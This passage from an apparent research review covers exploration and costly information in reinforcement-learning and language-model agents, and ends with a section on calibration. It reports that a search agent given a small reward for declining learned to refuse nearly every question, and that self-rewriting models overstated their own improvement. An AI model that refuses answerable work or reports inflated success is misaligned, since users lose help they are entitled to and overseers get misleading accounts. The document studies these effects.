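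Participants chose the news in more than 40% of rounds, counting those in which it was free, and gave up nearly 3% of their available winnings, although by Field and Bonsall's reasoning nobody should have paid for it. They bought the news less often as the price rose. In the first experiment, a model in which people dislike waiting in uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 participants better than one in which they care only about money.

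Bennett and colleagues suggest that this preference for information may be useful outside the laboratory because it encourages exploration. If so, evolution has produced animals that are partly motivated by exploration itself, which has always had a fitness cost, so the cost of information alone doesn't make a learner incurious.

### Damage that cannot be undone

Death is the fitness cost with no real counterpart in training. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied *asymptotically optimal* agents, which, in any environment that a computer could simulate, eventually do as well as is possible from wherever they have ended up.

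The guarantee forces the agent to keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after ten failures. There is a possible world that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the eleventh attempt would bring the maximum reward for ever. An agent that never made that attempt would fall short in that world, which the guarantee forbids. The same argument applies after any number of failures. (It assumes that the real world doesn't already offer near-maximum reward for ever.)

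Suppose a course of action has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent's chance of survival is at most 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000. In the long run the agent is certain to be destroyed unless it becomes "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for losing the ability to destroy itself. A slightly weaker version of the result applies to Thompson sampling and BayesExp, the two remedies for bad prior beliefs mentioned earlier.

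One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

A developer doesn't have to demand this guarantee. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that maximises its expected discounted reward may explore for a while and then stop. In their example, one option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% chance to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second option once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the option still gives 0 when tried at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls below 1%. Another trial would then reduce the expected average reward to at most 0.46, so the agent should stop exploring. The agent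 should stop sooner if trying the second option could also destroy it.

The paper also proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploring to a mentor, such as a person. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. This works only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid disasters, and the mentor's time is itself a cost of information.

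Deployment resembles Cohen and colleagues' dangerous worlds when an agent runs for a long time and its actions have lasting effects. An agent that deletes customer records without a backup, or sends a confidential file to the wrong person, can't undo what it did. Conditions are much closer to training for a coding agent that works on a disposable copy of a project, or for an agent that only reads files, provided that reading them doesn't change or expose anything.

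An agent trained only with resets may therefore be too bold in deployment. If it learned what a command does by running it, and the worst result was a failed episode, its reward gave it no reason to check first whether the command could be undone. But if its training penalised every kind of probe to prevent such accidents, the agent might also stop reading files, which is safe and could help it learn what the command does.

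## How much trained agents explore, with and without a price

If trained agents explore too little because information is costly, they should gather less of it as its price rises and gather it freely when it costs nothing. Researchers can test this by building a price into the reward during training and seeing what habits form, or by telling a trained agent the price and seeing whether it adjusts.

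An agent that responds correctly to the price of looking isn't under-exploring. Evidence of under-exploration would be an agent that fails to look when looking is useful and the price is low.

### When looking is free

Ye and colleagues used three text-based worlds (a house, a science laboratory and a crafting game) for the test described earlier, which counts the facts an agent finds in up to 100 steps without a task. They also gave each agent's notes to a second agent, always the small model Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in the same world. The last column of the table shows how much the notes changed the second agent's success rate, in percentage points.

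| Exploring agent | Facts found | Effect of its notes on the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Task training here means reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. The reward included no penalty for exploring, yet both models explored less after training. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 50 of its 100 available steps to about 9. A step limit during training could have implicitly penalized exploration, but the agents could have used all 100 steps in the test. This result contradicts the prediction that exploration recovers when information is free.

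Claude Opus 4.5, however, found nearly everything on the list, using between 62 and 98 steps depending on the world.

The last column is more surprising, because notes from the five smaller explorers lowered the second agent's success in all 15 comparisons across the three worlds. The comparisons within each world share a baseline, so a lucky baseline could account for several of the declines. The notes were free and the second agent could have ignored them, so Good's theorem rules out such a loss for an ideal chooser. The second agent must therefore have used the notes badly. Ye and colleagues suggest that shallow or repetitive exploration produces noisy and incomplete notes. However, the amount of harm doesn't follow coverage closely. Qwen3-4B found fewer facts after training, but its notes did less damage.

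Exploring less can be the better policy for an agent like this, even when the price is zero. In that case, an algorithm that rewards only finished tasks would discourage exploration.

Ye and colleagues reversed the effect by rewarding exploration directly. For every five ordinary task attempts, they included one in which the agent had no task and earned a reward equal to the share of facts it found. The table gives average success rates over the three worlds.

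| Model and training | Straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The middle column is the better evidence of a real shortfall because neither agent got extra steps there. The agent trained only on tasks was missing successes that a different policy could reach under the same rules. When it failed, it tended to repeat an invalid action. Its rate of repeated actions was 63.4%, compared with 24.9% for the agent trained on both. It never recovered from an error in these attempts, while the other agent recovered from about a fifth of its errors.

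Whether a separate exploring phase is worthwhile depends on the price of each step. The phase raised the success rate of the agents trained on both by a little over 2 percentage points. If it took 50 steps, it would be a net loss on a single task once each step cost more than about 0.0005 of the value of a success. But the same notes could serve ten tasks in the same house, which would make the break-even price ten times as high.

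Similar training produced the opposite habit in agents that answer questions with a search engine. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded such an agent only for correct answers, with no penalty for searching. By the 50th training step, the agent searched in nearly every attempt. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence to answer.

The difference probably lies in how soon the information helps. A search result often contains the answer to the current question, so an attempt that includes a search scores higher. Finding out what is in the next room seldom helps an agent fetch an apple from this one. Training on outcomes reinforces the kinds of exploration that help within the same attempt. If searching doesn't lower the score, training does nothing to discourage useless searches as long as the answer is still right.

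Unnecessary searches can even make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with and without search on answerable and unanswerable questions. Search improved accuracy on the answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but made the models 12.8% worse at declining the unanswerable ones. Many models kept searching for information that did not exist. Letting the models reason longer increased both effects.

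### Choosing among options

An agent in a bandit problem must give up the reward of the option that looks best whenever it tries an unfamiliar one. Researchers can compare the agent with algorithms that handle this trade-off well, such as UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest score.

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) found that language models of the time did not explore reliably in these problems, although some prompts helped GPT-4. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied why in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. With ten options and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the options on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models tried almost no new options after the first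 ten rounds.

The under-exploration was mostly not due to arithmetic errors. Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right option in 87% of its calculations. Even when the calculation was right, the model usually picked the best option it had already tried (58%) instead of the option with the highest score (21%). When the smallest model's recent history contained many repetitions of one choice, it made that choice again 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. Neither habit looks like a response to price, because such a response would depend on the rewards.

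Reinforcement learning increased exploration in this study. The smallest model tried fewer options after 10,000 updates, but by 30,000 updates its coverage was 12 points above where it started. When Schmied and colleagues added a reward of 1 for each untried option during training, coverage rose from 50% to 70% and regret fell. Making the models try every option once at the start helped most and brought the largest one close to UCB. These models could use the information well once they had it, unlike the second agent in the house and laboratory.

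Coverage alone is a poor measure of a shortfall, however. Suppose there are 20 options, each with a fixed payoff that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one trial reveals it. An agent with 50 rounds decides in advance how many options to try, and then stays with the best:

| Options tried | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| 6 | 40.7 |
| 9 | 41.4 |
| 20 | 38.6 |

It should try nine, or 45% of them. In the experiment with 20 options, the largest models also covered 45%, though the match is a coincidence because the real payoffs were noisy. The two larger sizes had less regret than UCB after 50 rounds. Schmied and colleagues call the lower regret an artefact of the short test, which is a fair objection if the aim is to measure long-run performance. But an agent that has only 50 rounds may be right to leave half the options untried. The models did worse than UCB with ten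 options, which is firmer evidence of a shortfall.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5 models on five-option bandits in episodes of 50 rounds, then tested them in 64 episodes of 300 rounds each. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model and some standard algorithms. "Greedy" means always picking the option with the highest average so far. The last column counts the episodes in which the agent never chose the best option from round 150 to the end.

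| Policy | Reward per round, first 50 | Reward per round, all 300 | Best option chosen | Episodes abandoning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 of 64 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0 of 64 |
| Model before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
| Model trained on bandit rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 of 64 |
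| Model rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 of 64 |

Before training, the model picked the option with the best average so far in only 49% of the first 50 rounds, against 83% for UCB. It tried other options far more than was worthwhile and got much less reward. Training made it greedier, and on average it chose the option that was actually best more often. But it also sometimes stopped choosing that option permanently, which the untrained model never did.

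Chen and colleagues warn that the trained models are prone to early failure, but the counts behind this warning are small. The difference between zero and six in 64 episodes is unlikely to be pure chance, but the difference between zero and three could easily be, as could the gap between UCB's three and its imitator's six. Measuring how much more often the trained models abandon the best option would take several hundred episodes.

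The imitator's own formula gives a better reason to take the warning seriously. With N for the number of times the agent has tried an option, t for the round and C for a constant, UCB scores each option as

average reward + C × √(log t / N)

The bonus for a neglected option keeps growing, because t rises while N stays the same, so UCB always comes back to it eventually. The model, which Chen and colleagues rewarded only for matching UCB's choices, settled on a different formula in its written reasoning:

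average reward + C × √(log(N + 1) / N)

For an option that has been tried four times, with C set to 0.5, UCB's bonus rises from 0.49 at round 50 to 0.60 at round 300. The model's bonus stays at 0.32 no matter how many rounds pass, so nothing leads the model to retry an option that started badly.

This matters little in a short episode. Over the first 50 rounds, greedy choice earned as much as UCB and much more than Thompson sampling, which spent those rounds exploring. Over 300 rounds, Thompson sampling nearly caught up. From round 51 onwards it must have earned about 1.05 a round, against 1.03 for greedy choice. At those rates it would take the lead at around round 500, so which of the two earns more depends on the length of the episode. These figures are approximate because the published averages are rounded.

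The training episodes also lasted 50 rounds. An agent that learns what works over 50 rounds and then runs for much longer has the short planning horizon described earlier, and will explore too little for the longer run. Chen and colleagues did add an estimate of future reward at round 50, at least when training on bandit rewards, which should weaken this effect. Neither study varied the price of a trial while keeping everything else fixed, so the bandit results are better evidence about agents' habits and horizons than about how they respond to price.

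### When the agent knows the price

Ding and colleagues did vary the price, and stated it in the instructions. When the model Qwen3-8B answered their questions about obscure facts, it could first retrieve a passage from a document collection. A right answer after retrieval earned only a fraction of the full reward, drawn uniformly from between 10% and 65%.

With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model retrieved on 97.7% of questions, and this rate hardly varied with how much retrieval reduced the reward. Figures from Ding and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often it should have retrieved. The model got 22.6% of answers right when it never retrieved and 57.8% when it always did. If all questions were alike, retrieval would therefore be worthwhile only when the model kept more than 39% of the reward after retrieving, which was true of about 47% of questions.

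| Strategy | Questions with retrieval | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 0.213 |
| Go by the price alone (calculated) | 47% | about 0.26 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 0.283 |
| Model with reasoning and its estimated chance of success | 65.3% | 0.293 |

Without reasoning, the model did worse than a rule based only on the price. With reasoning it did better than that rule, so its choices must have depended partly on which questions it could answer unaided. It still adapted only weakly to the price. According to Ding and colleagues, it mostly answered if it could produce a plausible candidate and retrieved otherwise.

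In the file task, as noted earlier, the trained agent probed first at every price. How much harm this does depends on what a failed run costs. Suppose only one feature of the file is in doubt, the best guess is right 67% of the time, and a probe leaves 0.8 of the reward. An agent that runs code first and fails will then probe and run it again:

| Reward left after each run of code | Probe first | Run code first | Better choice |
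|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.81 | Run |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | Run |
| 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.54 | Run |
| 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 | Probe |

The real files had three uncertain features, which makes running code first riskier than in this example, but running first still did well when the price of a run was low. Training reduced the number of probes from 2.67 to 2.13 per file but did not make the agent more willing to run code first.

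When trained with estimated probabilities for each feature, the agent did adapt its first move to the price. It earned an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent with the fixed habit. Ignoring the price was a clear fault, but it lowered the reward by only about 3%.

The same remedy helped much more in the simpler game of finding a prize in one of three boxes. Telling the model the probability that each box held the prize raised its agreement with the paper's optimal rule from 23% to 94% of games, and its average reward from 0.476 to 0.625. With reasoning switched off, the same information raised agreement only from 11% to 20%.

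These figures overstate how badly the model reasons about price. Much of the jump from 23% to 94% reflects missing information, because a player can't follow a rule that depends on probabilities it doesn't know. The rule is also not exactly optimal for three boxes, as shown earlier. The result does show that a fairly small model can balance price against probability when it has both numbers, but in most real tasks it would have to estimate the probabilities itself.

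### Paying to see

Simpler learning agents respond quite readily to a price on information. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) studied agents that lose some reward each time they observe their current state. An agent that chooses not to observe must rely on a model of how its actions change the world, which it builds from its earlier observations.

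In a chain of 11 positions with a fee of 0.05 per look, the agent looked often at first but stopped within 30 episodes, by which time it could predict where each move would take it. In a larger frozen-lake grid, it looked after about 10.5 of its 18.5 moves per episode, while a standard agent that looked after every move needed only 14 moves. Looking less often is roughly consistent with the theory of costly information, since an observation that the agent can already predict has no value.

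The fee gave the agent a reason to stop looking, but whether it stopped too soon depended on its starting estimates. Bellinger and colleagues gave it a small initial bias in favour of looking. When they made this bias very small and the chain unpredictable, the agent switched to its own model before the model was accurate. It lost track of its position and then needed more moves and more looks than agents with a larger bias. On a slippery version of the lake, they had to raise the starting value of looking to 10, although reaching the goal was worth only 1.

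Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, compared two designs of agent that received a bonus for each step without a look. The bonus was the same for both, but they looked at very different rates:

| Task | Steps with a look, first design | Steps with a look, second design |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 44% | 73% |
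| Swinging up a jointed arm | 69% | 49% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 39% | 75% |

The first design chooses an action and how many times to repeat it before looking again, while the second decides at every step whether to look. The first performed better on all three tasks, including the one where it looked on a larger share of steps. When one agent looks almost twice as often as another at the same price, price alone can't explain how much either explores. According to the paper, an agent may never look if the incentive against looking is too strong, or always look if it is too weak.

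### Charging for search during training

Tang and colleagues tried to reduce excessive search by subtracting a fixed penalty for search calls from the reward. The agent searched less, as the cost explanation predicts, but it also became less accurate than the agent trained without the penalty, and its training collapsed at around step 250. Slightly lower accuracy might be a fair exchange for fewer searches, but a collapse isn't, so the penalty caused real under-exploration here.

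Tang and colleagues give two reasons. A uniform penalty discourages necessary searches along with useless ones, and the right amount of search changes as the agent learns. The share of questions the agent could answer unaided rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Another likely reason is the way GRPO, the training method that several of these studies used, scales rewards. In the form that Ye and colleagues set out, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, as described earlier, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy question are correct, and four of them included a search with a penalty of 0.01. The rewards are 0.99 and 1, which scale to −1 and +1. A penalty of 0.20 would give the same scaled rewards, so in such a group the size of the penalty doesn't change how strongly GRPO discourages searching.

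On hard questions, searching often decides whether the answer is right, so the benefit outweighs the price and the algorithm still encourages search. But the algorithm strongly discourages search on every easy question, and the agent may learn to search less on hard ones too. An agent trained this way would respond more to whether there is a price than to how high it is.

The same scaling may help explain an extreme result in *To Answer or to Abstain* by Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026). They trained a search agent that could decline to answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining. Declining ends the task, so any reward for it makes searching less attractive by comparison.

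| Starting point | Reward for declining | Questions declined | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary model | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Model taught to search first | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| Model taught to search first | 0.20 | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| Model taught to search first | 0.80 | 44.1% | 42.6% |

A reward of 0.05 for declining was enough to make the ordinary model decline almost every question, although it could have learned to answer nearly half of them. If seven attempts in a group are wrong and the eighth is a refusal, scaling gives the refusal the same credit that a correct answer would have received in its place. Many groups would look like this early in training, when wrong answers are common.

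The other model had first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model. It declined more often as the reward for declining rose, but it didn't collapse. It had as much or more to lose by trying, so the difference came from how well it could already search. This fits the circular dependence, described earlier, between exploring and using the findings.

A better-designed penalty can limit searches with little loss of accuracy. Tang and colleagues first train without a penalty until accuracy stops improving. They then compare attempts with and without search on each question. If the agent can answer a question without searching, they penalize every search. If it needs to search, they penalize only searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt used. The penalty applies only to right answers, so the agent gains nothing by searching less and answering wrongly. With this method,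 a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7% accuracy over seven sets of questions with about one search per question. The most accurate rival method reached 49.8% but used 2.2 searches per question.

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, also trained an agent with a reward for accuracy and a penalty for each search. The agent learned to search selectively, and it was 7.6% more accurate on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Its decision to search also indicated that it did not know the answer, so they could use the agent to decline questions when search was unavailable.

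### More capable models

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026. For the strongest models, the most relevant evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which the player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) penalize exploration because exploratory actions count toward the score, along with those that carry out a plan. The score for each level is the ratio of a human baseline to the agent's number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that uses 30 scores 44% on the level, and one that uses 40 scores 25%.

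At first, the leading language models scored 0% on the ARC-AGI-3 preview games, while people scored 100%, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The paper's own program mapped every state it reached and worked through the untried actions, and it easily beat the language models. The language models therefore failed partly because they didn't explore systematically.

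The gap closed within a year. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8% until Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates that score to July. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with those features and at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

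ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. Brute-force methods still do, but Astra learned what it needed with less trial and error than the people did.

The standard software lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the maker's version also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. At the low reasoning setting, switching to the maker's version raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%, with the same games and the same price per action. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty with the standard software was probably keeping and using what it had found, rather than an unwillingness to explore.

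These games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and nobody varied the price of an action to see whether Astra would adjust. Astra's results rule out the idea that the most capable models are generally unable to explore efficiently, but they don't show how such a model would behave if the price of looking were ten times higher or lower.

### Too little looking, or a poor response to its price

The more common fault in these experiments is responding poorly to the price. Small models explored too little in Ye and colleagues' environments, where exploring was free, and retrieved too much in Ding and colleagues' task, where retrieval was expensive. The theorem about costly information predicts neither error. Habit explains both errors better, because an agent can keep looking as much or as little as suited its training tasks even when the price changes.

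Some of these agents did explore too little, and in two cases an incentive against searching was part of the cause. One was a fixed penalty for searches, and the other was a small reward for declining. Both applied whether or not a search was needed. The agents did much better when they had learned to search before the incentive was introduced, or when the penalty applied only to unnecessary searches.

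This judgement depends partly on what researchers chose to study. Several teams set out to reduce wasteful search, so they picked tasks where it was common, while Ye and colleagues set out to study premature action. A more direct test would train copies of one agent on the same tasks at several prices, including zero, and then change the price for each copy. If the price of information explained the shortfall, the copies trained with free information should explore about as much as the best policy, and the others should catch up when their price fell to zero.

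## How missing information affects calibration

An agent can lack information and still be calibrated. A scoring rule from weather forecasting measures ignorance and miscalibration separately.

### Splitting up a forecast's error

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of success, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect forecaster scores 0, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms:

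Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

The terms come from grouping tasks by their stated probability. Let s be the success rate within a group and b the success rate over all tasks.

- *Calibration error* is the average of (p − s)², with each group weighted by its number of tasks. It is zero for a calibrated agent. (Murphy's name for this term is "reliability", although a higher value is worse.)
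- *Resolution* is the average of (s − b)², weighted in the same way. It is high when the forecasts separate tasks that usually succeed from tasks that usually fail.
- *Base-rate uncertainty* is b(1 − b), which is the score of a forecaster who always states b.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) gives a more intuitive reading. The calibration error is how much the score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with the success rate of its group. The resolution is how much better these corrected forecasts score than always stating b.

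Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 60% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, so it succeeds on 35% of them on average. The agent can investigate to find out which kind of task it faces, but this doesn't change its chance of success.

| What the agent states | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 35% | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
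| 60% for easy tasks, 10% for hard | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.165 |
| Always 73% | 0.1444 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.372 |
| 90% for easy tasks, 40% for hard | 0.09 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.255 |
| 10% for easy tasks, 60% for hard | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.415 |

The agent that always forecasts 35% is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Investigating improves its score by 0.0625, entirely through better resolution. The agent that always forecasts 73% has the same information, so missing information can't explain its extra error of 0.1444. The agent in the fourth row has investigated and has more information than either, but it adds 30 points to every forecast and scores worse than the agent that always forecasts 35%.

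Missing information does not by itself harm calibration, because a correct forecast made with less information is the average of the forecasts that more information would allow. Here 35% is the average of 60% and 10%. An agent becomes overconfident if it gets this average wrong, for instance by treating every task as easy because it has seen no sign of difficulty. It would then always forecast 60%, with a calibration error of 0.0625.

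The last row shows that resolution does not depend on direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. An agent that always mistakes easy tasks for hard ones and hard tasks for easy ones has as much resolution as one that gets them right, since anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it.

The two faults also affect decisions differently. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure loses 1, and the agent may decline a task. The agent that estimates a 35% chance of success declines everything and earns 0. The well-informed, calibrated agent takes only the easy tasks and earns 0.10 per task on average. The agent that estimates a 73% chance takes everything and loses 0.30 per task.

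Expected calibration error, the measure Ding and colleagues used, is zero for the first two rows of the table, so it can't show that an agent has failed to investigate. The Brier score can, but only when comparing forecasts of the same outcomes. An agent that succeeds on 5% of tasks and always forecasts 5% scores 0.0475, better than any agent in the table, because its failures are easy to predict. When exploring also raises the success rate, as reading a file often does, the base-rate uncertainty changes too, so the Brier scores with and without exploring aren't directly comparable.

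### Options dropped after bad luck

Under-exploration can distort an agent's estimates if the agent treats a short record of results as the true success rate. The hot stove effect is one example. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, calculated the size of the resulting error for a very small case.

Suppose two tools each succeed half the time. An agent tries each once, then uses its third and last trial on the one that did better, or on tool 1 if they tie. The four possible results of the first two trials are equally likely. The table shows the success rate the agent records after the third trial, averaged over that trial's possible results.

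| First trial of tool 1 | First trial of tool 2 | Recorded rate, tool 1 | Recorded rate, tool 2 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Success | Failure | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Failure | Success | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

Both tools have an average recorded rate of 0.4375, although the true rate is 0.5. For tool 1, the whole shortfall comes from the third row, where the agent drops the tool after one failure. A second trial in that row would have raised the tool's recorded rate from 0 to 0.25 on average, and the overall average to 0.5.

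Nie and colleagues proved that this negative bias occurs whenever two conditions hold. First, an option must be more likely to be tried again when its record is better. Second, when the agent passes over an option, that option's record must not affect which of the others it picks. Greedy choice and some forms of UCB and Thompson sampling meet both conditions. In the simulations, more exploration reduced the bias for the best option. The bias faded to zero under a version of UCB but persisted under greedy choice, which sometimes gets stuck on a worse option.

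The error also disappears if many copies of the agent combine their trials. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that an option's expected number of successes equals its true success rate times its expected number of trials. In the example, each copy averages 1.75 trials of tool 1 and 0.875 successes, which gives a combined success rate of 50%. The bias appears when each copy calculates its own rate, because a copy that gave up after one failure then counts as much as a copy that tried twice.

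An agent could also avoid the error on its own by not taking its record at face value. If tools' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tool that fails its only trial still has a one-in-three chance of working next time. An agent that updates correctly from that prior would say so, and would be calibrated over many such tools. (Denrell's finding that most such learners still underestimate an option is consistent with this, because a minority overestimate it by more.)

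This mechanism makes an agent underconfident about options it has abandoned, so it can't explain why an agent would overestimate its chance of success with the tool it uses.

### The option that looks best

The last column of the table shows the opposite error. If the agent reports the observed success rate of whichever tool looks better, that rate averages 0.6875, although neither tool succeeds more than half the time. On average, the same three trials therefore give an estimate that is too low for each tool but too high for the apparent winner.

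*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is more likely to be too high. With three equally good options and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value by 0.85 on average. If the true values are instead 1 apart, this method picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The paper originally gave the 0.54 figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

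Shin and colleagues consider the two errors together. Trying successful options more often lowers their recorded averages, while reporting the best-looking option raises the reported average. They call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because the paper's theorem covers only an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. They also prove that lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best option, reports an option whose recorded average is always too high in expectation.

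Stopping on a success has the same effect. Suppose an agent's program passes a test 35% of the time. If the agent runs the test until the program passes once, then reports the share of runs that passed, the reported rate averages 57% by Shin and colleagues' formula.

Under-exploration leads to overconfidence when an agent picks the plan with the best record and trusts that record, because luck affects a record more when there are fewer trials. If three plans each succeed half the time, the best record overstates the true success rate by about 11 percentage points on average after 16 trials of each plan, and by about 3 points after 256.

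Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured a similar pattern in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of test questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on other questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

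But the inflated scores did not necessarily lead to bad choices. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, and over whole runs none did better than keeping whichever version scored higher. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average error in the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of three options vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in their estimates. The highest estimate averages about 1.2, but that option's true value averages only about 0.6. Halving every estimate makes them right on average without changing which option looks best. An agent that adjusts its estimates this way, by the right amount, therefore stays calibrated even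 after very few trials.

### Situations never visited

The third error concerns actions for which the agent has no record at all. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the *value* of an action, meaning the total reward that should follow it. A common rule for updating the estimate is

new estimate = reward + discount × highest estimated value in the next situation

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything itself, so it has to extrapolate the values of actions missing from the record. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that even if these estimates aren't too high on average, choosing the highest one favours overestimates.

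Suppose a situation offers ten untried actions, all worth 0.5, and the algorithm's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The estimates are right on average, but in 99.9% of such situations at least one is too high, so the algorithm, which uses the highest estimate, values the situation at 0.7. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this error then spreads to the estimates for earlier actions, because they depend on the value of this situation.

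An agent that can act would soon try one of the overrated actions, find that it is worth 0.5 and correct the estimate. Here the overestimate encourages useful exploration, as Fujimoto and colleagues note. The actions valued at 0.3 would stay underrated, as in the hot stove effect. If the agent can't collect new data, the overestimates stay as well.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot. One agent controlled the robot while a second learned from the same record with the same algorithm, and the second performed much worse in every trial. When they gave an agent a million steps of an expert's behaviour, it soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew without limit. They proposed keeping the agent close to actions in the record. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement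 Learning* (2026) proposes a method that favours actions with less uncertain values when it updates its estimates.

More careful statistics don't always prevent overestimating the payoff of the chosen option. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with randomised data, separate data for checking, and a linear model that predicts accurately overall. The option with the highest predicted payoff lies where there is little data, and its real payoff is zero.

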